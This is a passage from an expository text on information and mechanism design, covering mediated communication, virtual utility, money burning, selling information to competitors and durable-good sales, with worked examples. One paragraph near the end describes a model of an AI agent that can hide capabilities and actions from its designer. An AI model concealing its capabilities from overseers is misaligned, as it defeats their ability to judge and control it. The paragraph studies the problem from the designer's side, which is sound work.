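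The prosecutor's tie arises because all innocent defendants look the same. Suppose instead that a full investigation would reveal θ, the probability of guilt given all the evidence. Let θ be uniform between 0 and 0.8. Its average is 0.4, so the judge still acquits by default. Convicting gains the judge 2θ − 1 on average compared with acquitting, so the virtual payoff from convicting is 1 + β(2θ − 1). At β = 5/3, this is positive exactly when θ is above 0.2. The prosecutor recommends conviction in those cases, where θ averages 0.5, and the judge is just willing to obey. The judge convicts with probability 0.75, which is also the value of the priced problem. The only tie is at θ = 0.2, which has probability zero, so pointwise maximisation gives the right plan without using complementary slackness. The highest virtual payoff at each θ is zero up to 0.2 and then rises linearly, and it is also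 the convex price function that Dworczak and Kolotilin's method requires.

More generally, when the receiver has two actions, they tie in a state only if the sender's gain from switching between them is −β times the receiver's. If no ratio of the two gains has positive probability, ties don't matter, whatever the value of β. This condition fails when there are finitely many states, and the optimal plan then usually has to randomise in one of them. Like regularity, the condition depends on the distribution and can be checked in advance. But the sender still has to find β, whereas a seller facing a regular buyer can calculate the multipliers directly from the distribution.

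## A sender who could misreport

In the last section, the prosecutor got 60% of defendants convicted by committing to an investigation that nobody could tamper with. Suppose instead that the prosecutor already knows who is guilty and the investigator relies only on the prosecutor's report. The prosecutor would then report that every defendant was guilty, the judge would ignore the investigator's advice, and nobody would be convicted. This sender faces truth-telling constraints as well as the receiver's obedience constraints. Adding the truth-telling constraints to the objective, weighted by Lagrange multipliers, gives the closest counterpart in information design to Myerson's virtual utility.

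The construction comes from *The Value of Mediated Communication* (Salamanca Lugo, 2016). The journal version, which has the same title (Salamanca, 2021), has the same central result.

### What a mediator adds

The sender hires a neutral mediator before learning their type, and both players know the rule the mediator will follow. The sender then learns their type and reports it in confidence. The mediator draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the report, and recommends it to the receiver, who can ignore it. By the revelation principle, we need only consider rules under which the sender is honest and the receiver obeys.

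A 1985 example by Françoise Forges, which Salamanca Lugo retells, shows why the mediator matters. The sender's type is H or L with equal probability. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type H | 6, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Type L | 0, 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 0 |

With no information, the receiver takes action 2 and the sender's expected payoff is 3. A sender who could commit would get 4, by recommending action 3 with probability 2/3 when the type is H and 1/3 when it is L, and action 2 otherwise. The receiver would be just willing to follow either recommendation.

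Without commitment, a sender who talks directly to the receiver can't carry out this plan. Type L gets 6 from action 2 and 4 from action 3, so it would always send the message that leads to action 2, and type H would always send the other message. The messages would then reveal the type, and the receiver would respond to L's message with action 1 instead. In this game, no direct message changes what the receiver does.

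A mediator can carry out the plan because the sender chooses only a report and the mediator does the randomising. An honest type L gets 6 with probability 2/3 and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.33, compared with 4.67 from claiming to be H. An honest type H gets 2.67, compared with 1.33 from lying. Both truth-telling constraints are slack, so their multipliers are zero and the sender gets the full 4.

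### The formula and the theorem

When truth-telling constraints bind, their prices change the sender's payoffs. Let f(t) be the prior probability of type t, u(a, t) the sender's payoff from action a, and α(s|t) the price on type t claiming to be s. The sender's virtual utility is

V(a, t) = { [f(t) + Σ α(s|t)]·u(a, t) − Σ α(t|s)·u(a, s) } / f(t),

with both sums running over the other types s. This is Myerson's formula with the weight on each type set to its prior probability, because the mediator maximises what the sender expects before learning the type. As before, the prices on the lies that type t might tell add to the weight on its own payoff, and the formula subtracts what other types would get by claiming to be t. Salamanca Lugo calls the additions information rents and the subtractions signalling costs.

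Now let V̂(μ) be the sender's expected virtual utility when the receiver has belief μ and takes their best action, with ties broken in favour of the higher virtual utility. The theorem is

value of the best mediated plan = minimum over α ≥ 0 of the concavification of V̂, evaluated at the prior.

The proof starts as Myerson's does. At fixed prices, the sender's expected payoff plus the priced truth-telling constraints equals the average of V(a, t). The only remaining constraint is obedience, so the mediator faces an ordinary persuasion problem, as if they could verify the sender's type and the sender's payoff were V. Concavification gives the value of this problem, which is an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff from any honest plan. The original problem is a finite linear programme, and it has a feasible plan because the mediator can always reveal nothing. Strong duality therefore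 implies that the lowest bound across all prices equals the optimum of the original problem.

This approach assigns Lagrange multipliers only to the truth-telling constraints. The obedience constraints, which had multipliers in the prosecutor's problem, are built into V̂ through the receiver's choice of action.

### The financial analyst

Salamanca Lugo's main example is a financial analyst who knows whether markets are favourable (type H) or not (type L). An investor chooses one of three portfolios, which we call aggressive, house and defensive. The analyst wants to give good advice but also profits when the investor chooses the house portfolio. The analyst's payoff is listed first.

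| | Aggressive | House | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type H | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |
| Type L | −1, −3 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The investor chooses the defensive portfolio if the probability of H is below 1/5, the house portfolio if it is between 1/5 and 1/2, and the aggressive portfolio if it is higher. Suppose the prior is 0.1. With no further information, the investor chooses the defensive portfolio, and the analyst's expected payoff is −0.5.

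An analyst who could commit would produce beliefs of 0 and 1/5 with equal probability and get an expected payoff of 1.1. This requires recommending the house portfolio whenever the type is H, and with probability 4/9 when it is L. If the mediator has to rely on the analyst's report, type L will claim to be H and get 2 for certain instead of 0.89 on average. Full disclosure removes this incentive, because a type L who claimed to be H would get −1 from the aggressive portfolio instead of 0. But it gives the analyst an expected payoff of only 0.1.

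Let α be the multiplier on the constraint that L cannot gain by claiming to be H. Type H has no reason to lie, so the multiplier on its constraint is zero. The analyst's virtual payoff is 0 at belief 0, 2.2 − 2.22α at belief 1/5, and 1 + 10α at belief 1. Starting from a prior of 0.1, the mediator can induce belief 1/5 half the time and belief 0 otherwise, which gives 1.1 − 1.11α, or belief 1 a tenth of the time and belief 0 otherwise, which gives 0.1 + α. No other pair of beliefs does better, so the highest expected virtual payoff for a given α is the larger of these two numbers. It is lowest where they are equal, at α = 9/19, or about 0.474. The best plan under which the sender reports truthfully therefore yields about 0.574.

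| At α ≈ 0.474 | Aggressive | House | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual utility of type H | 5.74 | −6.47 | −5 |
| Virtual utility of type L | −1.53 | 3.05 | 0 |

No type wants to pass for L, so L's virtual utility is its real utility multiplied by 1.53. Type H's real payoff is highest from the house portfolio, but its virtual payoff is highest from the aggressive one. Replacing the house portfolio with the aggressive one lowers the payoff of a genuine type H by 2, but it lowers the payoff of a type L pretending to be H by 3. The mediator therefore sometimes recommends the aggressive portfolio, which neither type likes best, to make claiming to be H less attractive. The investor is willing to follow this recommendation because it comes only after a report of H.

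At this price, the virtual payoffs at beliefs 0, 1/5 and 1 lie on a single straight line. Three kinds of plan therefore tie.

| Beliefs produced | Analyst's real payoff | L's gain from lying | Virtual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1/5 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 0.574 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0.574 |
| 0, 1/5 and 1, in the right proportions | 0.574 | 0 | 0.574 |

Complementary slackness requires L's gain from lying to be zero, which determines the proportions in which to mix the first two plans. If the mediator secretly uses the first with probability w and the second otherwise, L's gain is 1.11w − (1 − w), which is zero at w = 9/19. After a report of H, the mediator recommends the aggressive portfolio with probability 10/19 and the house portfolio with probability 9/19. After a report of L, it recommends the house portfolio with probability 4/19 and the defensive portfolio with probability 15/19.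 Type L's expected payoff is 8/19 whichever report it makes. The investor's belief is 0 about 71% of the time, 1/5 about 24% of the time, and 1 about 5% of the time.

If the prior is above 1/2, the investor would choose the aggressive portfolio by default, and now type H wants to misreport, because a report of L would lead to the house portfolio more often. The mediator deters this by sometimes recommending the defensive portfolio after a report of L, since a type H who received that recommendation would lose 5. When the prior is between 1/5 and 1/2, the investor already chooses the house portfolio, and the analyst does best to say nothing.

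### How the value depends on the prior

With commitment, the sender's value is always a concave function of the prior. The analyst's value is not concave. The best mediated plan is worth 0 at a prior of 0, about 0.574 at 0.1, and 2.2 at 0.2, so its value at 0.1 is below 1.1, the average of the other two. A sender with commitment could reach that average by first releasing news that moves the investor's belief to 0 or 0.2, but here the news would have to come from the analyst, who wants to lie about it. The formula allows for this because the prior is both the point at which we evaluate the concavification and a term in the virtual utilities, so the whole graph changes with the prior.

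The value can also jump as the prior changes. In another of Salamanca Lugo's examples, the receiver has five actions and takes the lowest one when the probability of H is below 1/5. The lowest and highest actions are equally bad for type L, and the three in between are better. If the prior is below 1/5, the receiver will take an action in between only if the recommendation raises the probability of H, so the mediator must recommend it more often after a report of H. But then type L would claim to be H. The mediator can therefore use only the lowest and highest actions, and the value approaches 2.4 as the prior rises towards 1/5. At 1/5, the receiver is willing to take the second action without any information, and the value jumps to 3.4.

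### How many messages the mediator needs

The analyst has two types but needs three recommendations. In general, a sender with K types may need up to K². We can multiply the probability of each recommendation in an optimal plan by its own factor, the same for every type, without changing the receiver's belief after that recommendation, so the receiver still obeys. The factors must keep each type's probabilities summing to one, which gives K constraints, and satisfy the K(K − 1) truth-telling constraints. Choosing the factors is therefore a linear programme with K² constraints, which has a solution with at most K² positive factors. This matches the rule for constrained persuasion in the last section, where each extra constraint could require one more posterior.

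Salamanca Lugo gives an example with two types that needs all four. The types are equally likely, and each would like to imitate the other. The only optimal plan produces beliefs of 0, 2/5, 3/5 and 1. The beliefs 0 and 1 together arise with probability 1/21, but without them both types would lie. The sender gets about 1.62, compared with 1.7 under commitment.

### When the sender already knows the type

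The theorem assumes that the sender chooses the mediator before learning their type. Salamanca's *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* studies an expert who chooses afterwards. The expert knows which of two states holds. A decision-maker picks a number, and each of them wants it to be close to their own target. The expert's choice of mediation plan may reveal the state, and the decision-maker may then do better by ignoring the mediator. Myerson analysed this dilemma in 1983, and no single maximisation problem resolves it. If the expert would lie under a plan that disclosed the state, every plan that satisfies the incentive constraints is an equilibrium outcome. Salamanca narrows this set with several stricter criteria, but for some parameters more than one plan remains.

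### A sender who wants the same thing in every state

Many senders, such as the prosecutor, have a payoff u(a) that depends only on what the receiver does. Putting this into the formula gives

V(a, t) = w(t)·u(a), where w(t) = 1 + [Σ α(s|t) − Σ α(t|s)] / f(t).

Virtual utility is then the same payoff u(a) for every type, multiplied by a type-dependent weight w(t). Each multiplier on a truth-telling constraint raises one type's weight and lowers another's. These changes cancel when weighted by the prior probabilities, so the average weight under the prior is one. At belief μ, the receiver's action a has a virtual payoff of u(a) times the average of w(t) under μ.

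Corrao and Dai (2023), in *Communication Protocols under Transparent Motives*, derive the same expression directly in terms of beliefs. They multiply the sender's payoff by 1 + g·(μ − p), where μ is the belief, p is the prior, and g lists one multiplier for each state. As in Salamanca Lugo's theorem, concavifying the result and taking the lowest value over g gives the value of mediation. Their model allows infinitely many actions, so they need an extra condition to guarantee that some g attains this lowest value.

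The truth-telling condition also becomes simpler. All types rank the possible reports the same way, so every report must give the same expected payoff. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to zero covariance between the sender's payoff and the probability the receiver assigns to each state. If the sender's payoff tended to be higher when the receiver thought state 1 likely, reporting state 1 would bring an above-average payoff, and every type would report it. With n states, this condition adds n − 1 equations to the usual requirements, so the mediator never needs more than 2n − 1 messages.

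In one example, a seller on an online platform has a product that suits two buyers if the state is 0 and a third buyer if it is 1. Each buyer buys if the probability that the product suits them is at least 1/3. The seller therefore sells two units when the probability of state 1 is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is higher. If the prior probability of state 1 is 0.2, the seller can do no better than two sales by talking directly to the buyers. If the platform could verify the state, its messages would lead buyers to believe that the probability of state 1 is either 0 or 1/3, and the seller would average 2.6 sales. If the platform has to rely on the seller's report, the best plan gives an average of 7/3, or about 2.33.

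| Belief in state 1 | Probability | Sales | Weight at this belief | Virtual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/15 | 2 | 5/3 | 10/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/5 | 3 | 5/9 | 5/3 |
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 | −5/3 | −5/3 |

The platform produces the belief of 1/3 with probability 2/3 after a report of state 1, and with probability 1/3 after a report of state 0. Otherwise it reveals the state. Either report leads to 7/3 sales on average. The seller would never choose to send the message that loses two of the three buyers, but without it every seller would report state 1. The buyers also gain, with a total expected surplus of about 1.02, compared with 0.93 if they learn nothing.

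The weight on state 1 is negative, so each sale in that state lowers the virtual payoff by 5/3. This makes the virtual utility hypothesis hard to take literally here, since a seller in state 1 would have to act as if they wanted to drive buyers away.

### When the mediator helps

The platform plan works because a small change in the buyers' belief raises sales and a larger change in the same direction lowers them. Corrao and Dai show that, for almost every prior in games with finitely many actions, a mediator improves on direct talk exactly when beliefs like these exist. Along some line from the prior, there must be a nearer belief at which direct talk can give the sender more than it does at the prior, and a farther one at which it can give less. The farther belief affects the covariance more, so the mediator can offset the favourable message with a rarer unfavourable one.

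If the seller's prior is above 2/3, direct talk leads to one sale. No belief leads to fewer sales, so the platform cannot discourage lying and therefore cannot help. The prosecutor has the same problem, because a higher probability of guilt never makes the judge less willing to convict. At a prior of 0.3, for example, the best mediated plan gets nobody convicted.

Corrao and Dai prove that, for a sender of this kind, mediation achieves the commitment value only if direct talk does too. Suppose some messages in an honest mediated plan give the sender more than others. A sender with commitment could then use each message more often if its payoff is above average and less often if it is below, in proportion to the difference. The receiver's beliefs would still average to the prior because the covariance is zero. This change raises the sender's average payoff in proportion to the variance of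 that payoff, so the original plan fell short of the commitment value. A mediated plan that achieves the commitment value must therefore give the sender the same payoff from every message, and the sender could send those messages without a mediator.

The result depends on the sender wanting the same thing in every state. In Forges's example, the mediator achieved the commitment value of 4, while direct talk gave only 3, because the two types ranked the actions differently. The timing problem also disappears when the sender wants the same thing in every state. Corrao and Dai cite a result by Frédéric Koessler and Vasiliki Skreta that such a sender can get the same payoff whether they choose the mediator before or after learning the state.

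### Burning money to be believed

If no message is unpleasant enough to deter lying, the mediator can deter it by destroying some of the sender's money. In *Money Burning Improves Mediated Communication*, Liu and Yu (2026) let the sender authorise the mediator in advance to destroy an amount that depends on the report, up to a fixed budget. They attach a multiplier to the payoff from each report and show that the multipliers must sum to one. Dividing each by the prior probability of its type gives the weights w(t) above. When the budget is zero, their formula gives the value of ordinary mediation.

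If the weight is positive at the belief a message induces, the mediator burns nothing and the receiver breaks ties in the sender's favour. If the weight is negative, the mediator burns the whole budget and the receiver breaks ties against the sender. Liu and Yu call messages that lead to a negative weight "credibility-gaining".

Their example is a salesman who earns 1 if a customer buys. The customer buys if the product is at least as likely to be good as bad. With a prior of 0.3, this is the prosecutor's problem in another setting, so a sender with commitment gets 0.6 and one who relies on ordinary mediation gets nothing. Suppose the mediator can burn up to 2. The best plan is then as follows:

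- After a report that the product is good, the mediator recommends buying with probability 7/11. Otherwise, the mediator reveals that the product is good and burns 2, which leaves the salesman with −1 after the sale.
- After a report that it is bad, the mediator recommends buying with probability 3/11 and otherwise reveals that it is bad.

The customer is willing to follow a recommendation to buy, because the product is then equally likely to be good or bad. Both reports give the salesman 3/11, or about 0.27, after subtracting the burned money. A budget of 1 or less would not help, because a sale with burning would still leave the salesman at least as well off as no sale.

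With a larger budget, the mediator needs to burn money less often, and the salesman's payoff rises towards 3/7, or about 0.43. Liu and Yu prove that, for almost all receiver payoffs, any increase in the budget beyond the range of the sender's payoffs makes the sender strictly better off, unless mediation with burning is worth no more than direct talk. As the budget grows without limit, the negative weights shrink to zero, and the sender's payoff approaches what a sender with commitment would get by maximising the payoff of their worst-off type. In the example, the mediator can get a good product bought every time but a bad one only three times in seven, so the worst-off type gets 3/7.

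### Several receivers and several informed players

Salamanca Lugo's theorem doesn't extend to several receivers whose payoffs depend on one another's actions. The revelation principle still applies and the problem is still a linear programme, so the truth-telling constraints have Lagrange multipliers and virtual utility is well defined. But concavification no longer works because, as explained in the last section, each receiver's best action depends on more than their own belief about the sender's type.

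*When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies a harder case, in which every player has private information and also takes an action. A player can then lie to the mediator and also disobey the recommendation that follows. Dai and Merotto make this tractable by assuming quadratic payoffs, independent types, and players who each want to raise their own action when the others raise theirs. A player's expected payoff from a report then depends only on the average action of the other players and on how much the recommendation varies, which measures how much the player can learn from it. The mediator can therefore reward players with information, giving more to those whose reports lead the others to act less favourably.

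Whether this reward is enough depends on what the players know. Suppose competing firms set prices and each wants its rivals to charge more. If each firm privately knows its own demand, the mediator can sometimes reveal that every firm reported demand below some cutoff. A firm that reports low demand learns more about its rivals but faces lower prices from them. Dai and Merotto show that some useful communication is possible if and only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average.

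If firms privately know their costs instead, no mediator can get them to share anything useful, whatever the distribution of costs. A firm with higher costs wants to charge more, but it earns less on each sale and so gains less when its rivals raise their prices. The rival prices that would get firms to report honestly therefore conflict with the prices that firms would choose after hearing the mediator's recommendations.

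In this model, every type of every player does at least as well with mediated communication as with no communication. But whenever sharing information could raise the players' total payoff, the best honest plan achieves less than a mediator could by verifying the types.

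## Designers who both collect and disclose information

The competing firms in Dai and Merotto's model could misreport their demand to the mediator and then ignore its advice. Such a double deviation, a lie followed by disobedience, can benefit a participant even when neither lying nor disobeying alone would. The same problem can arise with a single participant whenever a designer asks for a type and then sends information that depends on the answer.

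### Lying and then disobeying

Suppose a promoter knows which of two bars is busy tonight. The left and the right bar are equally likely to be the busy one. Half of the customers are sociable and get 1 from going to the busy bar, and the other half are shy and get 1 from going to the quiet one. The promoter earns 1 when a sociable customer goes to the left bar and 1 when a shy customer ends up at the quiet bar. The promoter would like to send all sociable customers left and all shy customers to the quiet bar, and so earn 1 per customer. A sociable customer then expects the following:

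| | Obeys | Goes to the other bar |
|---|---|---|
| Reports being sociable | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Claims to be shy | 0 | 1 |

Only lying and disobeying together yields more than 1/2. The plan therefore satisfies every truth-telling constraint that assumes obedience and every obedience constraint that assumes honesty, so no multipliers on those constraints can bring the bound below 1.

The designer instead has to compare reporting honestly and following the recommendation with every combination of a false report and a rule for responding to recommendations. Suppose the constraint that deters a sociable customer from claiming to be shy and then doing the opposite of the advice has a multiplier of 1/2. Sending a shy customer to the quiet bar now has a virtual payoff of zero, because the 1 that the promoter earns is offset by the 1 that a sociable liar would get. For a sociable customer, the best virtual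 payoff is 2 if the left bar is busy and 1 if the right one is, which averages 1.5. Half of the customers are sociable, so the bound is 0.75. The promoter can reach it by telling everyone which bar is busy or by telling nobody anything.

The list of combined constraints grows quickly, since even three actions allow 27 rules for responding to recommendations after each report. Working with beliefs shortens the list, because a participant's payoff at a given posterior already assumes their best action there. Doval and Skreta use this to treat each type's information separately. The information meant for type s must give s at least a promised payoff, and must give every other type t no more than t's own promised payoff. With a Lagrange multiplier on each requirement, the designer's objective at each posterior becomes the designer's own payoff plus a multiple of s's payoff, minus multiples of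 the payoffs the other types would get there. The designer then concavifies this objective. With N states and M types, no type's information needs more than N + M posteriors.

### A receiver with private information

In some problems, double deviations need no separate treatment. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) studies a receiver who chooses whether to act. The receiver gets ω − r from acting, where ω is an unknown state and r is the receiver's private cost. The two are independent and lie between 0 and 1. The sender wants the receiver to act, and may also put a weight ρ on the receiver's payoff. The sender can ask for r before deciding what to reveal, but can't use money.

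A receiver with cost r who reports r′ and then obeys expects p(r′) − r·q(r′). Here q(r′) is the probability of a recommendation to act, and p(r′) is the average of ω with cases of inaction counted as zero. This has the same form as a buyer's payoff, with p in place of the payment. Honesty therefore requires that q never rise with the cost and that the receiver's payoff be

U(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ q(s) ds.

U(1) = 0 because a receiver with cost 1 can never gain by acting, and U(0) is the average state, E[ω], because a receiver with cost 0 can always act without loss.

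These end conditions also ensure that disobedience brings no extra gain. Ignoring the advice and always acting gives the same payoff as claiming a cost of 0, and never acting gives the same payoff as claiming a cost of 1. Doing the opposite of the advice is never best, because a recommendation to act is always better news about ω than a recommendation not to. So if lying about the cost brings no gain by itself, lying and then disobeying brings none either.

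Eliciting the cost turns out to add nothing. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a payoff function U is feasible if and only if it is convex and lies between the payoffs from no disclosure and full disclosure. They also show that the sender can produce any such U with a single announcement to all types. The slope of U determines how often the receiver's estimate of ω should fall below each level, and the upper limit on U ensures that some announcement produces those estimates. (The 2017 journal version has the same equivalence result.)

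The sender's problem can then be written in terms of U alone. If g is the density of the cost, the sender's expected payoff is

g(0)·E[ω] + ∫₀¹ U(r)·I(r) dr, where I(r) = g′(r) + ρ·g(r).

The weight I(r) serves as a virtual value. Leaving more rent to type r helps the sender when I(r) is positive, whereas in an auction rent is only a cost to the seller.

For example, let ω be uniform, ρ = 0 and g(r) = 6r(1 − r), so that most receivers have middling costs. Then I(r) = 6(1 − 2r), which is positive for costs below 1/2 and negative above. The sender does best to reveal the state when it is below 1/4 and otherwise to say only that it is above 1/4. The average state above 1/4 is 5/8, so on hearing this, every receiver with a cost below 5/8 acts. Overall, the receiver acts 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% under either full disclosure or none.

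The counterpart of regularity is log-concavity of g, meaning that g′/g never increases. When g is log-concave, revealing low states and pooling high ones is optimal for every distribution of ω and every constant ρ, and no weaker condition guarantees this. Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that can ban media outlets. The government does best by banning the outlets that criticise it most readily, and it would gain nothing more by forcing each reader to choose a single outlet.

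Eliciting the receiver's type can help if the receiver has three or more actions, or if payoffs aren't linear in the state. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Acting gives a cautious receiver −4, −2 or 1 and a keen receiver −1, −0.9 or 2. The sender wants the cautious receiver to act and the keen one not to. To get the cautious receiver to act as often as possible, the sender recommends acting always in the third state and half the time in the second, so this receiver acts 50% of the time. If everyone sees the same message, the keen receiver also acts 50% of the time. The sender can instead let the receiver choose between this advice and an alternative that recommends acting always in the third state and a quarter of the time in the first. The cautious receiver expects zero from either, so is willing to choose the original. The keen receiver prefers the alternative and acts only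 42% of the time.

### Selling information to a competitor

A designer who can charge for information can use payments again, but buyers may still ignore what they buy. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (Falconer, Ratha and colleagues, 2026) studies a firm that knows whether demand will be high or low and can sell this information to a rival. The rival's type θ is the probability it already assigns to high demand. The rival earns 1 by choosing the right action for the level of demand, and each correct choice lowers the seller's payoff by τ. Full information is worth the smaller of θ and 1 − θ to the rival, so its value is highest at θ = 1/2 and zero when the rival is already certain.

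Each information product recommends an action and has a fixed price. If τ is below 1, the seller need only consider products that are always right in at least one state. If a product is sometimes wrong in both states, the seller could make it more accurate in both by the same amount ε and raise the price by ε. Buyers who follow the advice would be no worse off, and the seller would gain (1 − τ)·ε. If τ is 1 or more, selling nothing is optimal for the seller.

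A single number then describes each product:

I = (accuracy when demand is high) − (accuracy when demand is low).

A fully informative product has I = 0. A product is uninformative if I = −1, when it always recommends the action for low demand, or if I = 1, when it always recommends the action for high demand. The variable I plays the same role as the probability of winning in an auction. If W(θ) is a buyer's chance of choosing correctly minus the price, then by the envelope formula its slope is I(θ). For buyers to report θ honestly, I(θ) must never fall as θ rises.

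Participation binds at both ends of the range. Buyers with θ = 0 or θ = 1 choose correctly without help, so they won't pay anything, and prices can't be negative. Hence W(0) = W(1) = 1, which gives the balance condition

∫₀¹ I(θ) dθ = 0.

Let F and f be the distribution and density of θ. Substituting out the prices and using the balance condition, the seller's profit is a constant plus the integral over θ of I·Φ₋(θ) where I is negative and I·Φ₊(θ) where I is positive, with

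Φ₋(θ) = F(θ) + (1 − τ)·θ·f(θ) and Φ₊(θ) = F(θ) − (1 − τ)·(1 − θ)·f(θ).

The balance condition ties all types together, so the seller gives it a multiplier λ and subtracts λ·I from the objective. Pointwise maximisation then sets I = −1 where Φ₋ is below λ, I = 1 where Φ₊ is above λ, and I = 0 in between. With θ uniform and τ = 1/2, different multipliers give the following:

| λ | Types who get full information | ∫ I(θ) dθ | Price of the uninformative product for types near θ = 1 |
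|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.267 to 0.6 | 0.133 | −0.133 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.733 | −0.133 | 0.133 |

At λ = 0.6, the seller would ask buyers who are sure that demand is high to pay for worthless advice, and they would stay away. At λ = 0.4, the seller would pay them 0.133 to accept it. A buyer who is sure that demand is low could then claim to be sure that it is high, take the money and ignore the advice. The seller would miss this double deviation if it assumed that buyers who lie about their beliefs still follow the advice. Only λ = 0.5 avoids both problems. The seller then charges 1/3 for full information, sells it to the middle third of types, and makes an expected profit of 1/24. Without competition (τ = 0), the price would be 1/4 and the expected profit 1/8.

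This shortcut requires regularity, which here means that Φ₋ and Φ₊ both rise with θ. If regularity fails, the seller irons each function separately and searches for the λ that restores balance. Falconer and colleagues give an example with density 1 + 0.6·sin(4πθ) and no competition. Types between about 0.22 and 0.38 receive a product that is always right when demand is low and right 78% of the time when it is high. At τ = 0.95, the same density is regular and the seller offers only full information, at a price of 10/21. For any smooth density that is positive everywhere, ironing becomes unnecessary as τ approaches 1, because the terms that can make Φ₋ or Φ₊ fall shrink to zero.

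Selling partial information can also let the seller avoid leaving rent. If the only types are 0.2 and 0.6, the seller can charge type 0.6 its full valuation of 0.4 for full information, and charge type 0.2 a price of 0.1 for a product that is always right when demand is low and right half the time when it is high. That product is worth 0.1 to either type, so neither keeps any rent. This would be impossible if the types were 0.8 and 0.6. Both would expect high demand, so any product useful to type 0.8 would be worth more to type 0.6.

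### A seller who cannot commit to future terms

In the third kind of problem, the designer's future self receives the information. Suppose a seller can choose today's mechanism but can't promise what to offer tomorrow if the object is still unsold. A buyer who reveals a high value and doesn't get the object today will face a high price tomorrow, so a buyer with a high value has a reason to hide it. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, prove a version of the revelation principle for this setting. The buyer reports a type, and the mechanism sends the seller a message that is the posterior the seller should hold. Whether they trade, and at what price, depends on the report only through that posterior.

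Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, derive the virtual surplus for a buyer with a low value L or a high value H. Let μ₀ be the prior probability of the high value. Selling today at posterior μ contributes

μ·H + (1 − μ)·[L − (H − L)·μ₀/(1 − μ₀)].

The average is taken over the posterior, but the low type's virtual value depends on the prior, because today's seller expects to leave rent to a high-value buyer with probability μ₀. If the seller waits, tomorrow's sales enter in the same way, multiplied by a discount factor δ. This gives virtual surplus as a function of the posterior, and the seller concavifies that function.

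Take L = 1, H = 2, μ₀ = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, with just two periods. The low type's virtual value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Tomorrow's seller will charge 2 if the posterior is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. The main options are:

| Posteriors and their probabilities | What happens | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (100%) | No sale today, then a price of 2 | 1.08 |
| 0 (40%), 1 (60%) | A high-value buyer pays 1.1 today, a low-value buyer pays 1 tomorrow | 1.02 |
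| 0.5 (80%), 1 (20%) | A high-value buyer pays 2, today with probability 1/3 and otherwise tomorrow | 1.12 |

The last option gives the point on the concavification. The seller learns little from a failure to sell, so that charging 2 is still worthwhile tomorrow. At the posterior of 0.5, tomorrow's seller is indifferent between the two prices, just as the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. A seller who could commit to charging 2 in both periods would earn 1.2, because a high-value buyer would have no reason to wait.

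Tomorrow's seller weighs rents differently from today's. At a posterior of 0.5, the low type's virtual value is zero for tomorrow's seller but −0.5 for today's. With many periods, the problem is therefore a game among the seller's successive selves. Doval and Skreta show that with two values and no last period, this game has a unique equilibrium, in which posted prices are optimal. A more optimistic seller opens at a higher price, which in this example can be 1, 1.1, 1.19 and so on. A seller with a prior of 0.6 opens at 1.1, then drops to 1, and earns only 1.02. Without a last period, the seller can no longer credibly threaten to keep charging 2.

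Posted prices can lose this advantage when the buyer's value has a continuous distribution. Doval and Skreta (2018) show that rationing may then do better. With values uniform on [0,1], two periods, and δ = 0.9, the best posted prices raise about 0.2327. Suppose the seller instead accepts offers from all buyers with values above 0.42, but delivers with a probability of only 48% and never learns who made an offer. Enough high-value buyers then remain to make a price of ½ optimal in the second period, and revenue rises to about 0.2339. The gain is only about half a percent, but it shows that controlling what the seller learns can be worth losing some immediate sales.

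The method can fail when the buyer has three or more possible values. A seller with full commitment can set a separate payment for each type, but here payments depend only on the posterior, and concavifying virtual surplus may produce fewer posteriors than types. Doval and Skreta point out that there may then be no payments that make the binding constraints hold, even if higher types trade more often. This problem doesn't arise with two types or a continuum.

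### Values that change over time

If the seller can commit but the buyer's value changes over time, virtual surplus has to account for how much today's private information reveals about later values. Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka developed the general theory in 2014. In a simple case, each period's value is a fraction k of the previous one plus an independent shock. An extra dollar of initial value adds kᵗ dollars to the value t periods later, so the deduction from that later value is kᵗ·(1 − F(v))/f(v), where v is the initial value. If initial values are uniform on [0,1], v is 0.6 and k = ½, the deduction is 0.4 at first, then 0.2, then 0.1, and the distortion fades because the buyer's initial information matters less in each later period.

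Double deviations return when the participant also takes hidden actions. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) considers an AI agent whose capabilities and actions the designer can't fully observe, though the designer can restrict its access to tools. The designer has to evaluate each false report together with the agent's best action after making it. A dynamic virtual surplus that omits the constraints against double deviations still gives an upper bound, but the bound is exact only if the rent formula holds and the resulting plan also deters those deviations. The formula can fail if an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one, because the truth-telling constraints then limit the slope of the rent from only one side.

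## Several dimensions, correlated types and other departures from the standard model

Besides one-dimensional and independent types, the auction formula assumes that the lowest type is the one that earns no rent, that bidders are able to pay, and that revenue is linear in the probability of winning. If one of these assumptions fails, the virtual value takes a different form, and sometimes no formula is available.

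### When a middle type has no rent

Suppose a dealer meets a trader who can either buy or sell one unit of a good. The trader's value v for a unit is uniform on [0,1], a unit is worth ½ to the dealer, and a trader who stays out gets zero. Traders with high values gain by buying and those with low values gain by selling, so the types that earn no rent are in the middle.

If the participation constraint binds only at type m, rent accumulates in both directions from m. The same steps as in the auction then give a virtual value of

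v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) above m, and v + F(v)/f(v) below m.

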